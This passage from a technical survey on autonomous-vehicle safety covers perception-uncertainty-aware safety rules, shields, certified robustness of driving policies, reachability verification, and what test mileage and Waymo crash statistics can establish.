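Another group of methods keeps the RSS rules but replaces the single measured state with a range of possible states. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) describes how to do this automatically for any controller already proved safe under perfect perception. The tool rewrites the controller to take only actions that are safe in every true state consistent with the measurement.

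Their example is a heater that must keep a pool between 30 and 40 °C, using a thermometer that may be wrong by 3 °C. If the reading is 29 °C, the original controller might heat the water by 11 °C. But the water could already be at 32 °C, and would then reach 43 °C. The rewritten controller heats it by between 4 and 8 °C, which is safe for any true temperature from 26 to 32 °C.

If the thermometer could be wrong by more than 5 °C either way, the possible temperatures would span more than the 10 °C allowed, so no single change would be safe. The designer would then need a better sensor or a weaker safety requirement. A car has the same problem when its sensors cannot distinguish situations where it must brake from those where it must not. The method also assumes a known limit on the error at every moment.

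Where no firm limit exists, a designer can accept a stated risk. Czarnecki explains that PURSS, short for "perceptual uncertainty aware RSS", applies the RSS rules to a set of credible world states at a chosen confidence level and requires an action to be safe in all of them. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the confidence in perception then becomes a lower bound on the probability that a permitted action is safe. The review also describes a useful test of whether a perception error leads the rules to permit an action that they would have blocked with correct information. An error that places the leader 5 m too far away can fail this test, while one that places it 5 m too close usually only slows the car down.

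Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, use a similar idea. They limit the probability that the distance the car really needs, $d_{\text{true}}$, exceeds the distance it keeps, $d$:

$$\Pr(d_{\text{true}} > d) \le \text{chosen risk}$$

If the leader's speed is the only uncertainty on the dry road, and its measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the car needs 46.0 m for a risk of 1%, 54.1 m for one in a million, and 57.9 m for one in a billion. In a simulated motorway merge, Bernhard and colleagues could trade safety against performance by changing the accepted risk.

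The extra safety seems easy to achieve in this example because a bell curve makes large errors extremely rare. A radar that locks onto the wrong vehicle can be wrong by 10 m/s, and such faults do not follow the curve. Koopman and colleagues avoid putting probability distributions into the RSS formula because doing so could remove much of the benefit of having a proof. They add that a car may have to react too quickly to collect enough readings to bring the uncertainty from sensor noise below a life-critical level, such as one failure in a billion hours. Their objection is fair for the smallest risks, but their own method also needs a probability to choose the domain.

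### Shields for partly observed states

A shield is a safety filter that restricts a controller's choice of actions in a formal model, usually one with finitely many states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) starts from a shield that assumes perfect perception. The perception network is then made to output a set of possible states instead of one, and conformal prediction uses labelled test data to make the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The new shield permits an action only if the old one permits it in every state of the set.

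The method needs no model of how camera images arise, so it is practical for neural networks. In a case study of an aeroplane taxiing autonomously, it reduced the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared with shields that assume perfect perception. But the guarantee is modest. With 99% coverage and one decision a second, the set would miss the true state about 36 times an hour. The intended guarantee also extends only one action ahead and assumes perfect perception afterwards. The 99% figure holds only if the data met in use are statistically similar to the labelled data, but the shield itself changes which situations the vehicle encounters.

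Scarbro and colleagues also prove a result for a whole drive, but only with perfect perception. If every permitted action carries a risk of at most $\lambda$, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$. With one decision per second for an hour, this bound is 97% for $\lambda = 0.001$, which is almost useless, and 0.36% for $\lambda = 0.000001$. However, the proof holds only if the shield always permits at least one action, which is less likely under a strict limit.

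Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid the problem of changing situations by estimating separately, for each true state, how often perception gives each possible output. Since the data are finite, they use a range for each rate. The shield combines these ranges with the history of actions and observations to find every belief $b$ about the true state that is consistent with them. It permits an action $a$ only if

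$$\min_{b}\ \sum_{s} b(s)\,\mathbf{1}[a \in \Omega(s)] \ \ge\ \beta,$$

where $\Omega(s)$ is the set of actions that the perfect-perception shield permits in state $s$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Even under the most pessimistic belief, the action must be acceptable with probability $\beta$ or more.

For example, suppose the shield initially gives a 10% chance that the leader is too close for the ego vehicle to accelerate. Perception then outputs "far", which it does in 2% to 8% of cases when the leader is too close and in 90% to 97% of cases when it is far. The chance that the leader is too close is then between 0.2% and 1.0%, so accelerating is barely acceptable for $\beta = 0.99$ but not for $\beta = 0.995$.

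More observations of "far" would reduce the chance further, which is the benefit of using the history. However, the calculation treats each observation as new evidence, so a frozen sensor that repeated a wrong "far" would keep lowering the shield's estimate of that chance. The guarantee does not cover such a fault because it requires the true error rates to lie within the estimated ranges.

Finding all the possible beliefs also takes a lot of computation. Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield on four standard problems, including the taxiing aeroplane and CartPole, and the version with a guarantee did not scale to the largest models. A version that samples only some of the beliefs did, but it has no such guarantee. An earlier shield, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), needs only a partial model of the environment. It considers which observations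 are possible but not how likely each one is, and Scarbro and Mangal found that this can make it too restrictive to be useful.

Both newer shields require the designer to know exactly how actions change the true state. They could help with the misread speed in the example, but not with a wet road missing from the model. An engineer could cover both kinds of error by building a separate shield for each small operating domain, but the car would still have to recognise the right domain with its existing sensors.

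### What is "reasonably foreseeable"?

No sensor can measure how hard the lead vehicle will brake, so someone has to choose a limit. The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 lists the minimum set of assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider. An overview by IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

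The standard describes common situations and names the quantities that need a limit in each. When the vehicle follows another car, the quantity is the leading car's maximum braking. For a car behind, the quantities include its response time and minimum braking. At a junction where a building or a bus blocks the view, the designer must assume that a hidden road user may be there and set limits on its assumed acceleration and braking, among other things. An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds lane changes and more types of road user.

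IEEE 2846 gives these limits as symbols, without numbers. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing and checking the values (IEEE, 2024). The 2022 overview found only two such assumptions in existing regulations. German rules let a car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats any need to brake harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency.

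Measurements can inform these choices but cannot settle them. The overview lists studies in which pedestrians crossed at about 1.5 m/s on average, while one person ran at 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the world's best sprinters. If designers assumed that every pedestrian might run that fast, the car could hardly drive past a busy pavement, but assuming 1.5 m/s would leave it unprepared for anyone in a hurry.

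In an interview in IEEE SA's *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles*, Jack Weast, a Mobileye vice president who chaired the working group, compares these values to speed limits. Regulators choose a speed limit to represent an acceptable risk, and Weast wants them to choose these values the same way. Using the German value of 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² increases the dry-road gap in the example from 37.7 m to 48.9 m, so about a fifth fewer cars fit on the road. Engineers can calculate the lost capacity but cannot decide whether the extra safety justifies it.

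The choice of values also determines who bears the risk. Assuming that pedestrians walk slowly saves time for people in cars but puts pedestrians in more danger. Koopman and Widen's criteria for acceptable safety include limiting the transfer of risk to vulnerable people, so a lower average risk is not enough to meet them. Under RSS, the values also affect blame, because a car that kept the required distance is not at fault if the car ahead brakes harder than the agreed limit.

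IEEE's working group states that the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction, or guarantee the safety of the whole system. Suppose a regulator sets the lead vehicle's maximum braking at 9 m/s², and the ego vehicle calculates that it needs a gap of 43.9 m on a dry road. If it keeps 45 m, it meets the requirement. But if its radar reads the lead vehicle's speed 2 m/s too high, it actually needs 50.3 m and can crash with a gap of 45 m.

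## Can the neural network itself be proved robust?

Researchers can prove that a driving network keeps choosing the same action when its observations are slightly wrong. For very small vehicle models, they can also prove that a vehicle controlled by the network avoids a collision for several seconds. Proofs that cover several kinds of uncertainty at once exist only for problems much smaller than highway driving.

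A safety filter works regardless of what the network computes, but it needs a separate rule for each traffic situation. A proof about the network itself would help in situations for which nobody has written a rule.

### Bounds on two Q-values

A trained network is a fixed formula, so a computer can feed it a range of inputs instead of a single number. Take a toy network for the ego vehicle behind the truck. Its only input is the measured gap $x$ in metres, and it has one hidden unit, $h = \max(0,\ x-30)$. Its two outputs are

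$$Q(\text{brake}) = 12 + 0.1h, \qquad Q(\text{keep going}) = 9 + 0.8h.$$

If the radar reads 32 m, then $h$ is 2, the values are 12.2 and 10.6, and the car brakes. The table gives the range of each quantity when the reading may be wrong.

| Largest radar error | $h$ | $Q$(brake) | $Q$(keep going) | Braking certified? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m | 1 to 3 | 12.1 to 12.3 | 9.8 to 11.4 | Yes |
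| 2 m | 0 to 4 | 12.0 to 12.4 | 9.0 to 12.2 | No |
| 5 m | 0 to 7 | 12.0 to 12.7 | 9.0 to 14.6 | No |

In the first row, the bounds prove that the network would brake for every true gap within 1 m of the reading. In the second row, the ranges overlap, but braking has the higher value throughout. The value of keeping going reaches 12.2 only when $h$ is 4, where the value of braking is 12.4. The method cannot prove this because it bounds the two outputs separately. In the third row, the decision depends on the error, since keeping going is better at a gap of 37 m.

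A real network loses precision in this way at many units. Computing exact bounds is NP-complete, so practical tools use looser ones. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) encloses each unit whose input could be positive or negative between two straight lines. This gives a bound on every output in one pass through the network.

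Their method, CARRL, also changes the decision. It picks the action with the highest lower bound, which for a 5 m error is braking (12.0 against 9.0). If $Q_l$ and $Q_u$ are the lower and upper bounds around the observation $\tilde{s}$, the loss from not knowing the true state $s$ is limited by

$$\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a) \ \le\ \max_{a'} Q_u(\tilde{s},a') - Q_l(\tilde{s},a).$$

In the example the right-hand side is 14.6 − 12.0 = 2.6, while the true loss is never more than 1.9.

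Everett and colleagues tested CARRL on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid a pedestrian by choosing among 11 headings. The network had two layers of 64 units, and computing the bounds raised the time per decision from 0.3 to about 1.9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. CARRL reduced collisions when the pedestrian's measured position was wrong. But when the researchers assumed very large errors, the vehicle drove away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal.

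### An unchanged action can still be wrong

Suppose the radar reads 42 m and may err by 5 m. Over that range, the toy network's value for "keep going" is at least 14.6 and its value for "brake" is at most 13.7, so the certificate holds for "keep going". If the true gap is 37 m, one more second at a closing speed of 10 m/s leaves 27 m. A car with good brakes needs 25 m, so it can still stop closing the gap in time. A car with the worn brakes from the truck example needs 31.25 m, so it hits the truck, although it would have avoided the collision by braking at once. The certificate was correct, but it covered only radar error and not brake wear.

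CARRL has the same limitation, because its guarantee assumes that the network learned the true Q-values. Allowing for sensing errors can still help indirectly. When Everett and colleagues made the other road user steer towards the vehicle on purpose, which never happened in training, a vehicle that allowed for errors in the other's position kept more distance and collided less often. The certificate does not cover this benefit.

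### Bounds on a whole drive

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the inside of the network, so it suits networks too large for interval bounds. The car adds random noise to each observation before the network receives it. The noise partly masks any small shift an adversary makes to the observation, which limits how much that shift can change the result.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, first apply this to single decisions. They average each Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation and prove that the best action stays the same for any error up to

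$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the averaged values of the best and second-best actions on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For values of 15 and 13 on a scale from 0 to 20, $r$ is only $0.14\sigma$. Tolerating a 5 m error would take noise of about 35 m, which would leave little of the original reading.

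One of their test problems was highway-env, with 25 input numbers, five actions and drives of 30 decisions. They used 10,000 noisy copies per decision, which took 2 to 9 seconds in their experiments. A small highway network may need less time, but the method is easier to use for analysis before driving than in a moving car.

Wu and colleagues also bound the return. One of their algorithms follows every action that an observation error could cause, builds a tree of all the resulting drives and finds the worst return among them. Ten decisions with five actions each allow up to 9.8 million drives, and some searches took four to five days. The algorithm also requires a deterministic environment, so the other cars would have to respond exactly the same way every time.

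Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, bound the outcome of a whole drive without certifying each decision. Their adversary has one budget $B$ for all its errors $\varepsilon_t$:

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\varepsilon_t\|^2} \le B.$$

If some event happens with probability $p$ when the only disturbance is the car's own noise, it happens under any such attack with probability at least

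$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\right).$$

This is hard to prove because an adversary can adapt to what the car has done so far. Kumar and colleagues show that, in the worst case, an adaptive adversary does no better than one that uses its whole budget $B$ to change a single number at the first step. It is then enough to compare two bell curves whose centres are $B$ apart.

The event can be any yes-or-no outcome, such as finishing without a collision. If 99.9% of the noisy drives finish without a collision, the guarantee is 98.2% for $B = \sigma$ and 86.2% for $B = 2\sigma$.

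This guarantee weakens as drives get longer. A constant error of 5 m in one number requires a budget of 27 m over 30 decisions and 71 m over the 200-second drives of the RRL-SG tests. To keep $B = \sigma$ on the longer drive, the car would need to add noise with $\sigma$ = 71 m to every gap it measures. Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in the video game Pong, where the certificates were useful for a single round but did not scale to a full game. For single rounds and for CartPole, their guaranteed scores were higher than the scores an undefended agent achieved under attack.

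Better training can strengthen the guarantee. Wang, Moore and colleagues (*CAMP in the Odyssey*, 2025) train the network to widen the margin between its best two actions. This method doubled the certified return in one CartPole setting, and in highway-env it beat training with plain noise at every noise level tested.

The probability $p$ comes from sample drives, 10,000 in these experiments. The guarantee covers the worst observation errors, but only the average behaviour of traffic in those drives. If real drivers behave differently, $p$ is no longer valid.

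A newer certificate might relax this condition. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) replaces the average return with a score that weights bad drives more heavily, and certifies that score against observation errors only. But the score has the same form as the one for distributionally robust training, $-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{-G/\lambda}]$, so a lower bound on it also limits how far the average return can fall when the conditions in the sample drives become more or less frequent. With $\lambda = 4$ and a certified score of 15, the average return would be at least 13.7 even if ice rose from 1% of drives to 17%. The paper does not develop this use, and it fails if the sample drives contained no ice.

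They also found that training with some aversion to risk usually raised the certified score, especially for large errors. Too much aversion lowered it again, because the policies became overcautious.

### Following the car and the network together

A bound on the return can hide a crash behind good results elsewhere. Closed-loop verification instead computes where the vehicle can go. The combined motion of vehicle and network is

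$$\dot{x} = f\big(x,\ \pi(x+e),\ d\big),$$

where $x$ is the true state, $\dot{x}$ its rate of change, $\pi$ the policy, $e$ the sensing error and $d$ any other disturbance, such as weak brakes or a driver who cuts in. The engineer sets limits on $e$ and $d$. The computer then finds every starting state from which some sequence of errors and disturbances leads to a collision within $T$ seconds. From any other starting state, no collision can occur in that time, as long as the limits hold and the equation is right.

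*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) does this on a grid of states. The calculation starts at the final time, where each grid point stores its distance to the nearest obstacle, and works backwards in small steps. At each step it looks for the errors that push the vehicle towards smaller distances. If a state's value is zero or less at the initial time, a collision is possible from that state.

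Their test vehicles have three numbers in the state, two for position and one for heading, and a constant speed.

| | Taxiing aircraft | Rover | Rover, comparison of tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | 5 m/s | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Verified controller | Steering formula using a camera network's estimates | Neural network | Neural network, two layers of 128 units |
| Time covered | 20 s | 5 s | up to 2.5 s |
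| Computing time on a graphics card | 2 s at most | 30 minutes for bounds on the network, 20 s for the rest | 17 s for bounds on the network, 10 s for the rest |

These are small networks and short times. At 30 m/s, a car covers 150 m in five seconds, about enough for one lane change.

The aircraft was proved to stay on the runway as long as the camera network's errors stayed within a limit that covered 99.68% of its errors on test images. With a limit that covered 99.7%, the worst errors could steer the aircraft off the runway. If the camera took one image a second and the network's errors were independent, about 6% of 20-image runs would include at least one error beyond the proven limit. Such an error would not necessarily cause an accident, but the proof would no longer apply.

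For the rover, the researchers compared the proof with ordinary simulation, using a version of the controller without a neural network. From each grid point, they simulated 10,000 drives with random errors and still missed many unsafe starting states. The worst case requires all the errors to push in the same direction, which random errors rarely do.

### Why the bounds loosen

Many other tools follow a set of possible states through time instead of using a grid, and store the set as a simple shape such as a box. Each step can add states to the box that the system can't reach. For example, if a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice its area. Drawing a new box after each of five such turns makes the final box 32 times as large as the true set, which has not grown.

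Lin and colleagues measured this effect by running NNV 2.0, a widely used tool of this type, on the same rover and network. NNV 2.0's set of unsafe starting states was 1.86 times as large as theirs after 0.5 seconds and 3.17 times as large after 2.5 seconds. A set that is too large still includes every unsafe state, but it can make a safe controller impossible to certify.

Each added uncertainty makes the set wider. Suppose radar errors make it uncertain whether the policy brakes, so the tool allows for any braking from 0 to 2.00 m/s² at every moment. After five seconds, the possible gaps to the truck span 25 m. If the truck may also brake at up to 2.00 m/s², they span 50 m.

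Part of this width is artificial. With a radar error of at most 5 m, the toy network always brakes at true gaps below 29 m and always keeps going above 40 m. A tool that stores only the overall range, say 25 to 50 m, must treat both actions as possible at every gap in that range. The resulting range is wider, so it permits still more actions at the next step.

A grid avoids most of this looseness but quickly becomes too large. With 100 points per number, a three-number state has a million grid points, and the 15-number state of RRL-SG has $10^{30}$. Even 10 points per number would give RRL-SG $10^{15}$ grid points, and if the time grew in proportion, the part of the rover calculation that took 20 seconds would take more than 600 years.

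### Models that join uncertain sensing and uncertain dynamics

In a robust partially observable MDP, an adversary chooses how the world responds, as in a robust MDP, and the policy cannot fully observe the state. A designer can include radar errors by making them part of the hidden state. A true gap of 27 m with an error of +5 m and a true gap of 37 m with an error of −5 m then produce the same observation, 32 m. The adversary can choose the error, the grip of the road and the truck's braking together, within limits the designer sets.

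*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is equivalent to a two-player game with hidden information. Each step of the model becomes two moves, in which the policy chooses an action and the adversary then chooses one of the extreme cases that the uncertainty set allows. For example, if braking succeeds with a probability between 0.90 and 0.99, the adversary picks 0.90 or 0.99, and can produce any value in between by choosing at random. Algorithms for such games can therefore solve the driving model. The result covers finite models with rectangular uncertainty, where the adversary chooses separately for each state and action.

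The equivalence also shows how hard the problem is.

| Requirement | Policy and adversary observe the full state | Both observe only part of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never enter an unsafe state, with certainty | Time proportional to the size of the model | Exponential time in the worst case |
| Never enter one, with at least a stated probability | Solvable, but no fast method known | Undecidable |

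"Undecidable" means here that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every model of this kind, whether a policy can stay safe with a probability of, say, 99.9999%. The result concerns driving without a time limit, so it doesn't rule out a proof for a particular policy or a drive of fixed length.

Certain safety is decidable, but checking it takes a lot of computation because a standard approach tracks every set of states that the car might be in. A model with 20 states has about a million such sets, and one with 100 states has about $10^{30}$. Dividing each number in a highway state into 10 levels gives $10^{15}$ states, and far more sets.

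Abstraction methods divide continuous motion into finitely many cells. *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Badings and Abate, 2025) gives conditions under which a policy computed for the cells keeps its guarantee on the real system. The vehicle must have a matching action for every action in the cell model. For every disturbance that can then hit the vehicle, the cell model must contain one with the same effect on the probabilities of what happens next, so that the guarantee accounts for every real disturbance.

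They applied this to a vehicle described by four numbers, two for position, one for heading and one for speed. Its heading was subject to random noise, and its steering response and drag were known only within ranges. The method computes a policy that reaches a target and avoids obstacles with a guaranteed probability. It treats the noise as random and assumes that an adversary chooses the steering response and drag from within their ranges. It builds a new policy rather than certifying a trained network.

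The vehicle's policy receives the true state, so the analysis leaves out sensing errors. As in other robust MDPs, the adversary may change the steering response at every step. Badings and Abate point out that treating the response as fixed but unknown leads back to a partly observed model, which is far harder to solve. They also note that the number of cells tends to grow very quickly as the state gains variables. With 10 cells per variable, their vehicle would need 10,000 cells and the highway policy $10^{15}$.

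### Which combinations have a certificate?

| What may be wrong | Kind of proof | Problems treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observations, for one decision | Bounds on Q-values or on the chosen action | highway-env, 25 numbers |
| Observations in the worst case, traffic varying by chance | Smoothed bound on the return | highway-env, 30 decisions |
| Random motion and unknown vehicle properties, with perfect sensing | Abstraction | Vehicle with 4 numbers |
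| Observations and dynamics, both in the worst case | Closed-loop verification | The equations allow both, but the test cases vary only the observations of vehicles with 3 numbers |
| Observations and dynamics, both in the worst case | Robust partially observable MDP | Finite models, with exponential time for certain safety |

Car-following may be the best place to try a combined proof for a network. Its state can be as small as three numbers, the gap and the two speeds, and the rover's state also has three. The network would have to take only these numbers as input. A verifier could treat radar error as $e$, and worn brakes and the truck's braking as $d$. A policy that also changes lanes needs the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars, which makes the state too large for a grid.

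## What can testing and road mileage establish, and what do regulators require?

No proof yet covers a lane-changing policy under both faulty sensing and changed dynamics at once, so evidence that the car is safe has to come mostly from driving it and counting failures. A record with no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### The rule of three

Suppose a policy crashes on each drive with probability $p$, independently of its other drives. The chance that $n$ drives all end without a crash is

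$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when $np = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$, and it is lower still if $p$ is larger than $3/n$. So after $n$ trials without a failure, the failure rate $p$ is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

RRL-SG had no collisions in 500 simulated drives per traffic condition, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% per drive on its collision rate. Each drive lasted 200 seconds at about 31 m/s, or 6.2 km, for a total of 3,100 km per condition. The test therefore rules out only rates above roughly one collision per 1,000 km, in that simulator and with that traffic. The average US driver has one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, so a policy that crashed 800 times as often could still have passed.

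The 500 drives were also not fully independent, because they came from only five trained policies. If one training run in five produced a policy with a dangerous flaw, the probability that none of the five policies had it would be $0.8^5$, or 33%. More drives with the same five policies would not change that probability.

Comparing a self-driving car with human drivers requires human crash rates. The first three rows below use estimates from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, for the five US areas where it has driven most. The last row uses a typical US average of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. The third column gives the distance a car would have to drive without the type of event in that row to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than a human driver.

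| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one | Equivalent in RRL-SG test drives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash with any injury | 3.91 | 770,000 | 200,000 |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.68 | 1.8 million | 460,000 |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.23 | 13 million | 3.4 million |
| Death | 0.011 | 270 million | 71 million |

No real fleet goes that long without an event, and each event increases the distance needed. A small advantage over humans takes even more driving to detect. If a car caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, it would take about 7 billion miles to distinguish the difference from chance.

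### Making rare failures happen more often

Simulated miles are easy to generate, but a good policy fails so rarely that the tester learns nothing from most of them. Suppose the car ahead makes an emergency stop in one drive in 100,000, and the policy crashes in 2% of those cases. Estimating the rate of these crashes to within about 20% takes about 25 crashes, or about 125 million drives.

Accelerated testing makes the dangerous event common and then corrects for having done so. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of traffic situation $x$ on the real road and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered simulator. The estimate is

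$$\hat{P}(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{drive } i \text{ crashes}]\ \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

If the car ahead now stops suddenly in half of all drives, each resulting crash counts as $0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002$ of a crash. Producing the 25 crashes takes about 2,500 drives, 50,000 times fewer than before, and the estimate is the same.

The saving applies only to the danger that the tester thought of. If the other 1,250 drives, in which nobody stops suddenly, are all free of crashes, the rule of three shows only that other kinds of crash happen in fewer than about one drive in 400. The estimate is also proportional to $p$, so if real drivers make emergency stops ten times as often as the tester assumed, the true crash rate from this cause is ten times the estimate.

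Adversarial testing ignores how likely events are and searches for any sequence of them that ends in a crash. It is the quickest way to find out that a policy is bad, as Wei and colleagues showed by attacking DARRL. But it doesn't produce a crash rate, and a search may find no crashes because it was a poor search.

Near misses are a third way to work around the shortage of crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission submitted a working paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), that tested near-miss indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large set of recorded drives. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. Both are useful warning signs, but a policy whose reward or filter depends on following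 distance could score better on that indicator without becoming as much safer in other respects.

All of these methods need simulated traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle. In a replay of recorded traffic, the car behind carries on as recorded even if the ego vehicle brakes, so a sensible manoeuvre can end in a false crash and an inconsiderate one can go unpenalised. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replay insufficient for this reason and recommends closed-loop simulation, where the other vehicles respond. However, the simulated drivers' reactions come from a model, which nobody can check in situations too rare to have been recorded.

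### What the road record shows

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. Per million miles, they were in 0.71 crashes with an injury and 0.30 with an airbag deployment, both 82% below the human benchmark. Waymo counts every crash, whoever was at fault. It reports 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, or 47 fewer than expected, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 50. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) reported that by June the total had passed 271 million miles and the reduction in these crashes was 95%.

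The gap is too wide to be due to chance, even with only three observed crashes. Given that count, the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between 83% and 99% if the benchmark is right.

Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They raise the human injury rate because they assume that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.7 per million miles instead of 3.91, and the reduction would be 73% instead of 82%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries are not corrected this way, and they show reductions at least as large. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot adjust for the time of day, although crashes are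 more frequent late at night.

An earlier peer-reviewed paper used much the same method on 56 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives its main results as 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 96% fewer at junctions. At the current benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 13 serious crashes over that distance, so an 85% reduction leaves about two. With so few crashes, the estimate was more uncertain than the later one, and the true reduction could have been as low as about 44%.

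*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is the best outside check. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report far more minor incidents than human drivers do, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22% met this standard, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car with no driver. Waymo's resulting crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, with a range of about 59% to 75% after allowing for chance in the 64 crashes. This range does not include the uncertainty from the researchers' judgement about which crashes to keep.

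The results varied by city, which a single national percentage hides. There were 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little.

In Waymo's own data, the smallest improvement is in front-to-rear crashes, with 73 injury crashes compared with an expected 139. These make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably ran into the Waymo car. According to Turnbull, the IIHS researchers found that Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Under RSS, the crashes in which a Waymo car is hit from behind would be the other driver's fault. They still injure people, and a car that brakes without apparent reason can contribute to them.

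Andrew Hawkins of The Verge reported that some safety advocates call the data incomplete (Hawkins (2026)). IIHS president David Harkey considers the cars safer "on a limited scale" but finds federal data collection too weak to monitor a large expansion. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate other companies' crash rates, and Waymo's record is not evidence of how safe those companies' cars are.

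The comparison is also with the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. Waymo would like to compare its cars with attentive, sober drivers but knows of no way to measure how many miles they drive. For deaths, even a perfect record over 271 million miles would be only just enough to show that the cars match the human average. Waymo's tables combine deaths with serious injuries, which is reasonable at this stage but doesn't show how the cars compare on deaths alone.

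### Why a good record may not carry over

The record covers particular software in particular places. When the software changes, the old miles count in full only if the new version is no worse, which is what testing is supposed to establish. From March to June 2026, Waymo's fleet drove about 17 million miles a month. If the company released an update every month and a version had no serious crashes that month, the rule of three would put its serious-crash rate below 0.18 per million miles, only slightly under the human rate of 0.23. A month of driving would establish almost nothing about the death rate. A developer must therefore argue from simulation, or from the small size of the change, that the earlier record still applies.

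Choosing a policy because it had a clean test record can also make it look safer than it is. A policy that crashes in one drive in 200 has an 8% chance of completing 500 drives without a crash. If developers test a dozen such policies, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. The rule of three therefore applies only to a policy chosen before the test.

The roads, the weather and other drivers' habits are different in a new city. Waymo notes that none of the cities in its data has significant snow, so the record leaves out the icy conditions that caused the largest gaps in the RSS calculations. Other drivers may also change their behavior as they get used to the cars. If people learn that a driverless car always yields, they may cut in front of it more often, and its record will then come from traffic conditions that no longer exist. As fleets grow, the cars will also meet more cars running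 the same policy, and in the Tartu experiments such cars had developed a right-of-way habit that no human driver shares.

Finally, cars running the same program do not make independent mistakes. If the program misjudges floodwater, every car in the city can make that mistake on the same afternoon. Turnbull lists reports from Atlanta of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, driving into active crime scenes and stranding passengers in floodwater. Such incidents hardly affect a crash rate because few of them injure anyone, but they share a single cause, which could do serious harm in a worse flood.

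The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), takes a similar view of emergency scenes. In a letter of 8 July 2026 to developers of driverless cars, quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it called interference with police and other first responders a "functional insufficiency" rather than a rare edge case. The agency described "a clear pattern" of such interference. Cars had blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

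According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems from June to the end of 2025. Between June 2025 and July 2026, its follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. Those investigations and recalls may include some involving driver-assistance systems, which fall under the same reporting order.

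### How much of this is reinforcement learning?

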